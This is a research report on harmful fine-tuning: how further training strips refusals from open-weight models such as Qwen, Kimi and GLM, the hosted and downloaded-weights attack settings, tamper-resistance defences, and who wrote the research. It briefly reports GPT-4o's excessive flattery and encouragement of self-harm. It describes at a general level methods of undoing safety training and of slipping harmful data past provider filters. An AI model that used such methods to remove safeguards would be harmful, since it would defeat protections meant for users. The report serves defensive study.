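# Harmful fine-tuning and tamper resistance in Chinese AI safety research and open-weight releases

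## Open weights, safety training and harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens or removes a language model's safety behaviour, intentionally or not. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies have become the main publishers of capable open-weight models. Over the same period, researchers at institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong have written many papers on harmful fine-tuning and how to resist it.

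### How a model acquires its safety behaviour

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers that determine its output are called parameters, or weights, and a mid-sized model has billions of them. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining, in which software runs the model over a huge body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Later training on questions and good answers turns it into an assistant. Safety training is part of this later stage. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on pairs of answers in which one is safer than the other. Many papers call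 this safety alignment.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, and it works the same way whatever the purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical dialogues, while an attacker uses the same procedure on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to comply. Researchers measure the amount of fine-tuning in steps. Each step is one update of the weights, commonly made after the model has processed 16 or 32 examples.

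Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model takes more memory than most people can afford. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method at Microsoft. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user chooses a small rank, r. In GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues also corrected only two kinds of matrix in each layer, so the file of trained weights shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and run the result as an ordinary model at the original speed.

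Fine-tuning a smaller model takes only modest hardware. The documentation for Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, includes a script that trains the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B with LoRA in 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which fits on a single card that the ModelScope platform offers for free. The script uses 2,000 general examples and 600 about the model's identity. After training, the model gives its name as "swift-robot" instead of Qwen. This example is harmless, but refusals are also trained responses, and the same tool can overwrite them.

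### Refusing and being unable

A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious may still hold the relevant knowledge, because safety training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves what it learned in pretraining in the weights. An attacker who fine-tunes such a model needs to add little new knowledge. A model that never learned the material is harder to fine-tune for this purpose, because the attacker must first find the missing knowledge and put it into training data.

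O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this second case in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering documents about dual-use biology out of the training text for some of them, and measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas attackers had consistently undone safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps or fewer. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

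Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works against harms that depend on precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but fails against propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply with a harmful request, which require no particular facts. If they are right, developers cannot protect a model's refusals by filtering its pretraining data and need another safeguard.

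A developer who releases a base model alongside the assistant gives attackers a model with no dedicated safety training, and so with less refusal behaviour to remove. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and counted answers that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text may account for some of these refusals, although LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests.

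Such refusals look fragile. In a follow-up check in the post's comments, the older base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests under a bare prompt and all of them under a prompt that described a helpful and polite assistant. This suggests that the base model refuses because it is continuing a text in which an assistant would probably decline, so anyone who has the model may be able to reduce refusals by changing the prompt.

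### The two attack settings

Research on harmful fine-tuning covers two settings. In hosted fine-tuning, the attacker is a customer who uploads data, while the provider trains and runs the model and keeps the weights. In the downloaded-weights setting, the attacker has the weights and controls all further training.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can do | Upload harmful or disguised examples; on some services, choose training settings | Train on any data for any length of time; edit weights or internal activations directly; switch off filters |
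| What the defender can do before the attack | Strengthen the model's safety training | Filter pretraining data; strengthen safety training; test the model against tampering; release it in stages |
| What the defender can do during and after the attack | Screen the data; change the training method; test or repair the tuned model; monitor its use; withdraw it | Trace modified copies that come to light |

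*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), gives the fullest description of the hosted setting. A user uploads a dataset of which some share, p, is harmful. The share can be zero, since ordinary data sometimes erodes safety too. Some users upload harmful data on purpose, perhaps to create legal trouble for the provider, whose server will deliver the harmful answers. Others fail to check their data, which Huang and colleagues consider the more common case. They also assume that the user has no control over the training process or its settings.

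Commercial services can give customers more control than that assumption allows. Alibaba Cloud's *Fine-tune models in the console*, updated in December 2026, lets customers choose the training method, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and up to 200 passes over the data. The company keeps the trained weights, which customers cannot download. Fine-tuning is also cheap. Alibaba Cloud's *Introduction to model fine-tuning* lists ¥0.006 per 1,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B, so three passes over a thousand examples of 500 tokens each would cost ¥9.

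When fine-tuning is hosted, the provider's checks restrain an attacker. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on its hosted GPT-4 models. Before training, the service screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and fails the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed a set rate. Customers cannot change the thresholds. A host can also close the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI gives no safety reason for the change, but a publisher of open weights could not similarly stop people from fine-tuning a model it had released.

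*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. Users can trivially disable any filter that comes with the model, and nobody can monitor its use centrally or recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to its hosted GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

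Nearly all of the developer's remaining opportunities therefore come before publication. One is staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and can still change the safeguards or the plan. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that defences that act while a customer fine-tunes the model, or repair the model afterwards, depend on a provider running the training, so only defences built into the model before release also work for open weights.

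An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights still faces limits. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, assume a budget too small to train a language model from scratch, because an attacker with that much computing would not need anyone else's weights. Data may be a tighter constraint than computing. Anyone equipped to run 100 training steps can run several thousand at little extra cost, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, whereas a set of biology test questions and documents of the kind they used cost more than $200,000 to build. The need for data hinders an attacker trying to teach a model knowledge it lacks much more than one trying to remove its refusals, since examples of compliance are far easier to write.

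One model can fall under both settings. Alibaba offers hosted fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, which anyone can also download, and Microsoft hosts fine-tuning of Qwen-32B. For such models, the host's screening stops only attackers who choose to use its service. Researchers still test the two settings separately. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, a defence paper from November 2026, reports experiments in each. A defence's success against a customer who can only upload data is weak evidence that it will work against an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process.

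### Measuring attacks and defences

Two measures recur in this research. The harmful score is the share of a model's answers to harmful requests that a classifier judges harmful, so lower is safer. Fine-tune accuracy is how well the model performs the legitimate task it was fine-tuned for, such as the proportion of school mathematics problems it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues measured both on Llama2-7B after fine-tuning it on a sentiment-classification dataset mixed with harmful examples. The harmful score rose substantially with the share of harmful data, but fine-tune accuracy barely changed, so a customer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

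Harmful scores from different papers are often not comparable. Some authors use a trained classifier, others ask GPT-4 to rate each answer on a five-point scale, and others search for stock refusal phrases. A low score can also have a cause unrelated to safety. Hossain and colleagues grade answers from 0 to 1, partly on how specific and convincing they are. They measured 0.31 for the unmodified base version of Mistral-7B and 0.64 for its instruction-following version, and they attribute the gap mainly to the base model's poor grasp of instructions.

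A defence has two aims, resistance and stability. Resistance means that safety survives fine-tuning, as indicated by a low harmful score afterwards. Stability means that legitimate fine-tuning still works, as indicated by a fine-tune accuracy close to that of an undefended model. The survey by Huang and colleagues adapted this pair from Rosati and colleagues, who use the words a little differently. Rosati and colleagues use "stability" for the model's general ability before anyone fine-tunes it and "trainability" for its capacity to learn harmless tasks. Fine-tune accuracy therefore measures what the survey calls stability and Rosati and colleagues call trainability. Rosati and colleagues also require generalization, which means that the defence should hold against harmful data the defender has never seen.

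They also distinguish two strengths of resistance. Let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful training, and φ the highest level the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires f(t) ≤ φ for every t. Weak resistance requires only that crossing φ takes more steps than the attacker has the resources to run. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, which leaves weak resistance as the practical goal.

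The following figures are invented. They show how two imaginary defences might compare with no defence when an attacker trains the model briefly or for longer.

| Invented example | Harmful score before the attack | After 100 steps | After 2,000 steps | Fine-tune accuracy on a harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 62% | 78% | 93% |
| Defence A | 5% | 12% | 74% | 92% |
| Defence B | 3% | 6% | 9% | 58% |

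Defence A might satisfy a host that limits each customer to a short training run, since it barely reduces accuracy. It would do little to protect downloaded weights, because an attacker can keep training. Defence B holds out for longer but also impairs fine-tuning for honest customers. Whether that rules it out depends on the setting. Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected, but they expect people who only want to do harmless training to create strong pressure to undo such a defence.

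The table also doesn't show whether the attacked model remains capable, which matters in practice. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the attack that made Qwen3-8B most harmful, full fine-tuning cut the model's accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired readily complies with harmful requests but gives little useful help. Their main comparisons therefore include only attacks that lowered the model's test score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

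### Open release as a possible cause

Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models, and Chinese research groups study how to stop people from tampering with weights. The first fact does not necessarily explain the second, because hosted fine-tuning raises much the same research problem without any open release. Evidence on whether open release led Chinese groups to this problem could come from whether the papers appeared before or after the major releases, the attack settings and motives stated in the papers, and the researchers' ties to companies that publish weights. Comparing these groups with groups in other countries, and checking whether Chinese developers adopted any of the defences, would help to separate the influence of open release from the topic's worldwide popularity.

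## What Chinese developers released and why

### The release record

Chinese developers were publishing weights well before DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to the practice. In the summer of 2023, the startup Baichuan released Baichuan-7B, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released InternLM-7B, and Alibaba released Qwen-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. Many Chinese labs at first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight family, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues.

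Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 that September. DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of a hedge fund, released V2 in May 2024 and V3 on December 26. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1's ability and low cost shocked investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before in US history. Alibaba released Qwen3 on April 29, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on July 11, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-4.5 on July 28. By December 2025, on a leaderboard where users compare models' answers, 22 open models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

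The 2026 flagships were much larger. DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 on April 24, in versions with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, and followed it with V4.1-Flash in September. Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on July 27 and of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on August 28, a few days after the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

Moonshot and Z.ai briefly staged the release of these flagships, launching them on their own services first and publishing the weights 11 days later for Kimi K3, 12 for K3.1 Pro and 14 for GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back because the model had become better than planned at finding security vulnerabilities. Moonshot simply announced K3.1 Pro with a deadline for the weights.

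### Base models and licences

Some developers released a base model as well as an instruction-following assistant. Moonshot did so for Kimi K2, DeepSeek for V3, and Alibaba for most sizes of Qwen3, though not the largest. But Moonshot AI's pre-release page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), listed one planned model and no separate base version. Without a base version, an attacker would have to remove K3's refusals, so tamper resistance would matter more than it does for K2.

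Licences became more permissive in 2025, and then some became stricter in 2026.

| Model | Weights published | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3-billion-parameter version | September 2024 | Alibaba's research licence | Research use only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices; the licence also grants patent rights |
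| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Moonshot's own | Companies that sell access to hosted models and earn over $20 million a year need a separate agreement |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Z.ai's own | Companies with turnover above $10 billion need a security review before offering the model as a service |
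| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | October 2026 | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |

Willison (2026) quotes the two Kimi licences in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The K3 licence's threshold is low enough to cover almost every cloud platform that resells models, according to the newsletter Interconnected, but a company or researcher can still use the model internally for free. Brand and Lambert (2026) say in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence while other developers' terms have become more restrictive.

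The new conditions apply to large companies that host models for others, not to private fine-tuning. Z.ai's terms explicitly allow it, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). An attacker who removes a model's refusals at home falls below every threshold in the table and would probably ignore a prohibition if there were one.

### How widely people use the models

Nobody knows exactly how many people use open-weight models, because the models can run on private machines. The available figures come from individual platforms, mainly Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models.

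Meinhardt and colleagues report that between August 2024 and August 2025, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads and models from American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in the Taipei Times in April 2026 that Qwen alone had more than half of the world's open-model downloads, but she did not explain how that share was calculated. It can't be compared with the 17.1%, which is a share of all Hugging Face downloads, including those of many small models that do not generate text. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since one company's servers may download the same model many times.

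Counts of derivative models are more informative about fine-tuning. A derivative is a model made by modifying another, usually by fine-tuning. The ATOM Project found that 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models, though the people who modified them could be of any nationality. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also counted uploads in 2025 and found more derivatives of Alibaba's models than of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined. By August 2026, Qwen had more than 200,000 derivatives and a billion cumulative downloads, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion paper from the Takshashila Institution in India.

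These counts include only models that people chose to upload. In March 2026 the American coding startup Cursor confirmed, after long speculation, that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An attacker has even less reason than a company like Cursor to announce a modified model.

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In a study of 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, the share going to Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. This measures actual use, but only among OpenRouter's customers, so it leaves out people who go directly to ChatGPT and anyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

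### What the companies say

In a 2024 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, called open source more a cultural behaviour than a commercial one and said that contributing to it earned the company respect. He also thought that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection, because competitors catch up.

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, changed his position on open release. In March 2024, when Kimi was still closed, he said that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to release it openly, and that companies that had fallen behind might do so to cause disruption. In August 2025, after releasing Kimi K2, he described open release as partly a belief and partly a market strategy. He expected it to attract customers who would build on the model, such as a legal startup training its own specialised agent on K2, but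 he did not expect it to improve the base model.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says the company releases free models because they increase demand for AI, and the people who adopt them need computing power to train and run them. Alibaba sells that computing power through its large cloud business.

Yang and Tsai expect other people to train the published models further. A defence that made all fine-tuning difficult would therefore remove much of their companies' commercial reason for publishing the weights.

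### What analysts infer

Kotasthane and colleagues argue that free models undercut closed competitors. A Chinese model that is good enough for most commercial uses limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge, even if it doesn't beat the best American model. That leaves the American companies less money for research. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, says Chinese companies share their models because they cannot win with closed ones, and each builds on the others' releases. The effect on prices is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a company published its weights to hurt competitors. Yang comes closest to saying so in his remark about laggards, which he made before his own company opened its models.

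The case that open weights help adoption abroad is more concrete. Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers there began using its models. Customers who would not send sensitive data to a Chinese company's servers can also run an open-weight model on their own servers.

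There is little evidence on whether open release helps these labs recruit. Meinhardt and colleagues write that researchers at the labs see it as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community, and Thorbecke cites a former employee of the code-sharing site GitHub who regards openness as a source of talent. Neither source compares hiring at open and closed labs.

Analysts disagree most about the role of computing power. US export controls have restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. A lab may have enough chips to train a strong model but too few to serve everyone who wants to use it, and publishing the weights lets other companies supply the hardware. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity. Willison notes that seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights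 came out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, thinks limited computing power makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject the shortage as the main cause. They point to reports of spare capacity at Chinese cloud providers. They also note that Alibaba, which has more computing hardware than any other Chinese company, has released the most open models, whereas smaller startups often tried to sell closed ones first. But in 2026 Alibaba closed some of its best models while Moonshot, short of capacity, opened K3, which weakens this second argument. Chan's more modest view fits the record better. A shortage gives some companies an extra reason to publish, but cannot account for Alibaba's earlier releases.

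Meinhardt and colleagues argue that the success of models with permissive licences also put pressure on other developers to release openly. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent advocates of closed models, yet the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. By then Chinese developers had something like a shared expectation that strong models would be published as open weights, and official policy encouraged such releases.

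### Disagreement about openness

Not every company has followed the expectation. Alibaba had released three proprietary models by April 2026, which Thorbecke interprets as an attempt to offset its costs. It also kept the weights of Qwen-3.7 private, but on July 19 it promised to open those of the next version, Qwen-3.8, probably in response to a speech by President Xi Jinping, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*.

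Sources disagree about whether ByteDance releases open models. Thorbecke writes that the company has always kept its models closed, but The Strategist reports that it releases some openly and withholds its flagship image and video generators. The Strategist's account is more specific, and Meinhardt and colleagues also list ByteDance among the companies developing open models.

People inside companies disagree about openness too. Moonshot technicians told a writer for The Strategist, who visited in May 2026, that the research team favoured openness because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. This account comes only from the technical side, but Moonshot's next major release, K3, was a compromise between the two positions. Its weights are public, but large hosting companies need a commercial agreement. Tang Jie, a co-founder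 of Z.ai, argued in 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs".

### How far open models trail closed ones

Removing a model's safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on a common scale, and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it.

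On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows each day until a better open model appears. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, someone who strips the refusals from K3.1 Pro gets roughly the general ability that the best closed services offered three months earlier, without those services' filters and monitoring. The companies behind those services may have had equally strong private models sooner.

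K3.1 Pro ranks differently in other comparisons. When it launched in October, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Agent Arena, which ranks models using more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave them long tasks, placed it first among open-weight models but 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

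The gap between models can also be smaller in a dangerous skill than in their overall scores. By Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6. GLM-5.3 still trailed both at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, although its score on one test of this skill, ExploitBench, rose to 54.4 from the previous version's 24.4.

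Hardware limits who can tamper with the strongest models. The weights of K3.1 Pro occupy about 5.6 terabytes at ordinary precision and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far more than a single consumer machine can handle. Even with LoRA, an attacker has to run the whole model. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, roughly ten times what fine-tuning Qwen3-8B takes. An attacker working at home is therefore limited to models far weaker than K3.1 Pro, and retraining the leading open models requires owning or renting a large group of servers.

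## Who wrote the research: a count by institution

A count of papers can test whether Chinese groups wrote much of the research on harmful fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' survey, first posted in 2024 and extended since, provides a list to count. One table lists 23 attacks and another lists 38 defences, with dates from August 2023 to February 2026.

The tables don't list institutions, so these have to come from the first page of each paper or from another document that states where the authors worked. An author's name is not evidence of where they worked. In the table below, a paper has a Chinese institution if at least one author worked at one in mainland China or Hong Kong. A paper stays under "unknown" until a document shows whether this is the case.

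| | Papers listed | Chinese institution | No Chinese institution | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, 2023 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks, 2024 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Attacks, 2025 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| All attacks | 23 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Defences, 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Defences, 2024 | 28 | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Defences, 2025 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Defences, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All defences | 38 | 2 | 3 | 33 |

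The survey dates one attack, Flower, to February 2024, but its own reference list gives 2025, so the table puts it there.

Only 13 of the 61 papers have documented institutions, and four of those 13 include a Chinese one. That 31% share can't be generalised to all 61 papers because the 13 are not a random sample, and four of the 13 come from the survey team's own university. If c papers out of n have a confirmed Chinese institution and u are unknown, the true share lies between c/n and (c + u)/n, which gives 9% to 74% for attacks and 5% to 92% for defences. These ranges are too wide to confirm or refute the premise, but the identified papers do show which groups were involved and what they worked on.

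### Attacks

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 4, 2023), the earliest attack on the list, showed that a small set of harmful examples could undo the safety training of open-weight models. Counting only first authors would classify the paper as American, because Xianjun Yang was at the University of California, Santa Barbara. But Xiao Wang of Fudan University contributed equally, and four of the seven authors worked at Fudan or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory had published InternLM-7B a few months earlier, and the paper attacked the chat version of that model along with seven other models.

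The survey dates two more attack papers to the following day and treats all three as concurrent discoveries. Those two papers are among the unknowns, which matters more than it would for later work because they helped found the topic.

The other attack paper with a confirmed Chinese institution is *Your Agent May Misevolve*, from September 2025. The newsletter AI Safety in China attributes it to the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others but does not give the first author's affiliation. The paper is only loosely an attack, because it studies how AI agents can become less safe as they learn from their own activity, without anyone trying to remove their safeguards.

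Six attack papers have no Chinese institution:

- Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, list one unaffiliated author and two from the research group Palisade Research.
- *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), an attack on OpenAI's hosted service, came from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford.
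- Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, worked at the Illinois Institute of Technology, six other American universities, and Oxford.
- Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, acknowledge ties to the Oxford Internet Institute and Google DeepMind.
- Bowen and colleagues studied whether larger models are more vulnerable. Their institutions come second-hand, from the reference list of *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), which gives the research organisation FAR AI, Berkeley, Cambridge and McGill.
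- Virus, a method for getting harmful data past a provider's filter, has the same five authors as the survey, all at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

### Defences

Both defences with a confirmed Chinese affiliation have a first author at a Chinese institution. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduces the memory that Vaccine, an earlier Georgia Tech defence, needs during safety training, so that the training fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Most of its authors were at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou, with others in Shenzhen at Pengcheng Laboratory and Sun Yat-sen University. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a collapse trap, which makes a model lose its general ability when someone trains it on harmful data. Its first author and four co-authors were at Nankai University's College of Cyber Science.

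Some of the unknown cases probably belong to the same groups. Guozhi Liu, Weiwei Lin and Qi Mu, who co-wrote Targeted Vaccine at South China University of Technology, also co-wrote Pharmacist (October 2025), which selects better data for safety training, and Surgery (February 2026), which changes how the model is fine-tuned. Counting these two would bring the Chinese total to four of 38 defences. Three more list an author called Li Shen, which is also the name of the Sun Yat-sen researcher on Targeted Vaccine. If this is the same person, still working in China, the total rises to seven, or 18%. The table leaves all five as unknown because one shared name is weak evidence and people change jobs.

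The survey's table omits other Chinese work, and its caption describes it as a selection. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits a different team at South China University of Technology with SDD, which trains a model to answer harmful questions with harmless, irrelevant responses, so that malicious fine-tuning damages its ability to follow any instruction. The newsletter also credits the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance with a method that adjusts safety-related neurons to reduce fine-tuning risks, and Peking and Tsinghua universities with a way to erase harmful knowledge so that retraining doesn't restore it. Five of the Nankai group's CTRAP authors also wrote *Gradient surgery for safe LLM fine-tuning*, which the survey cites but leaves out of the table.

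The four papers in the tables and the three from the newsletter make seven with a documented Chinese institution. That is enough to show a sustained Chinese contribution across several universities and two research institutes, but not to show that Chinese groups wrote most of the research, or even an unusually large part of it.

### Georgia Tech and its Chinese collaborators

Three of the best-known early defences, Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, are American work. Everyone who wrote them also co-wrote the survey, which lists them at Georgia Tech. The survey's acknowledgements list grants from the US National Science Foundation, an IBM award, funding from Cisco and a Google fellowship for the lead author, Tiansheng Huang. Huang is also the first author of a fourth defence, Antidote, but the table lists it as unknown because three of its co-authors have no documented institution.

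Huang's documented link to China is through collaboration. Huang co-wrote nine of the 38 defences: the four just named, plus Targeted Vaccine, CTRAP, Pharmacist, Surgery and Panacea. Targeted Vaccine and CTRAP list Huang without an institution.

Huang, Li Shen and Weiwei Lin worked together before harmful fine-tuning was a research topic. According to the survey's reference list, they co-wrote a 2022 paper on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. At least in Guangzhou, then, an existing research partnership may have brought the subject to a Chinese group. Chinese open-weight releases could also have had an influence, but this explanation doesn't depend on it.

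These connections also affect the count, because Huang and colleagues compiled the list. They started with 14 papers, including Vaccine and Lisa, used Google Scholar to find later work that cited them, and then checked the references of the papers they found for anything missing. Huang alone collected and screened the papers. Searching by citation easily finds work by a team's own collaborators, who are likely to cite its earlier papers. Huang co-authored both confirmed Chinese defences in the table, so removing Huang's nine papers would leave no confirmed Chinese defences.

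The survey could also be missing Chinese work for several reasons. Its reported search terms, such as "tampering attack" and "harmful fine-tuning", are all English, which makes papers in Chinese hard to find. It selects papers that fit its model of hosted fine-tuning. Some studies of downloaded weights appear anyway, but the criterion could exclude research closely tied to open release. The survey's text mentions SDD, which the newsletter describes as a defence for open-weight models, but its table has no row for it.

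The yearly totals don't measure how the field grew either. Huang and colleagues report completing their initial search on September 20, 2024, and added later papers selectively. The drop from 28 defences in 2024 to six in 2025 partly reflects that selection, since the reference list contains many 2025 defences that the table omits.

### BeaverTails

Chinese researchers have had a clearer influence through data. BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, pairs harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers. In a recount of the survey's defence table, it appears in 16 of the 38 rows. Fourteen papers use it as their only source of harmful examples, and RepNoise and SOMF combine it with others. Datasets from the American company Anthropic are the next most common source, appearing in four rows. Only two of the 23 attacks use BeaverTails.

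The dataset suits this research because a researcher can use its safe answers for safety training and its harmful answers to the same questions to simulate an attack, while keeping some questions aside for testing. The Peking University team also trained a classifier that grades the answers and is free to run, whereas grading with GPT-4 requires paid access. In the Georgia Tech experiment on Llama2-7B described earlier, BeaverTails supplied the safety training examples, the harmful part of the customer's data and the classifier that produced the harmful score.

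CTRAP depends just as heavily on BeaverTails. Yi and colleagues took 5,000 examples for safety training and 5,000 harmful ones from an expanded version of the dataset, tested the models on 1,000 of its questions, and graded the answers with its classifier.

This reliance on one source makes results easier to compare, but it also means that any flaw in the data or the classifier affects many papers. When Huang and colleagues tested the classifier, it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Yi and colleagues found that it sometimes treats an answer to a harmful question as unsafe unless the answer explicitly refuses, which penalises defences that make an attacked model produce nonsense. They therefore report a second harmful score based on the answer alone.

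Nine of the 16 papers are defences that Tiansheng Huang co-wrote, and all nine use BeaverTails. A group that has built its training and testing code around one dataset has good reason to keep it for the next paper, so the 16 papers do not represent 16 independent decisions to use Chinese data.

The attack study *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service with two sets of 100 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, another Peking University dataset. The answer marked as more helpful was unsafe in one set and safe in the other.

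None of this shows that the Peking University team was interested in harmful fine-tuning when it built BeaverTails. The paper introducing the dataset appeared in July 2023, about three months before the first attack papers in the survey, and its title describes the data as a way to improve safety training. Other researchers used the dataset's harmful answers to study how to reverse that training.

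### Is the Chinese share unusually large?

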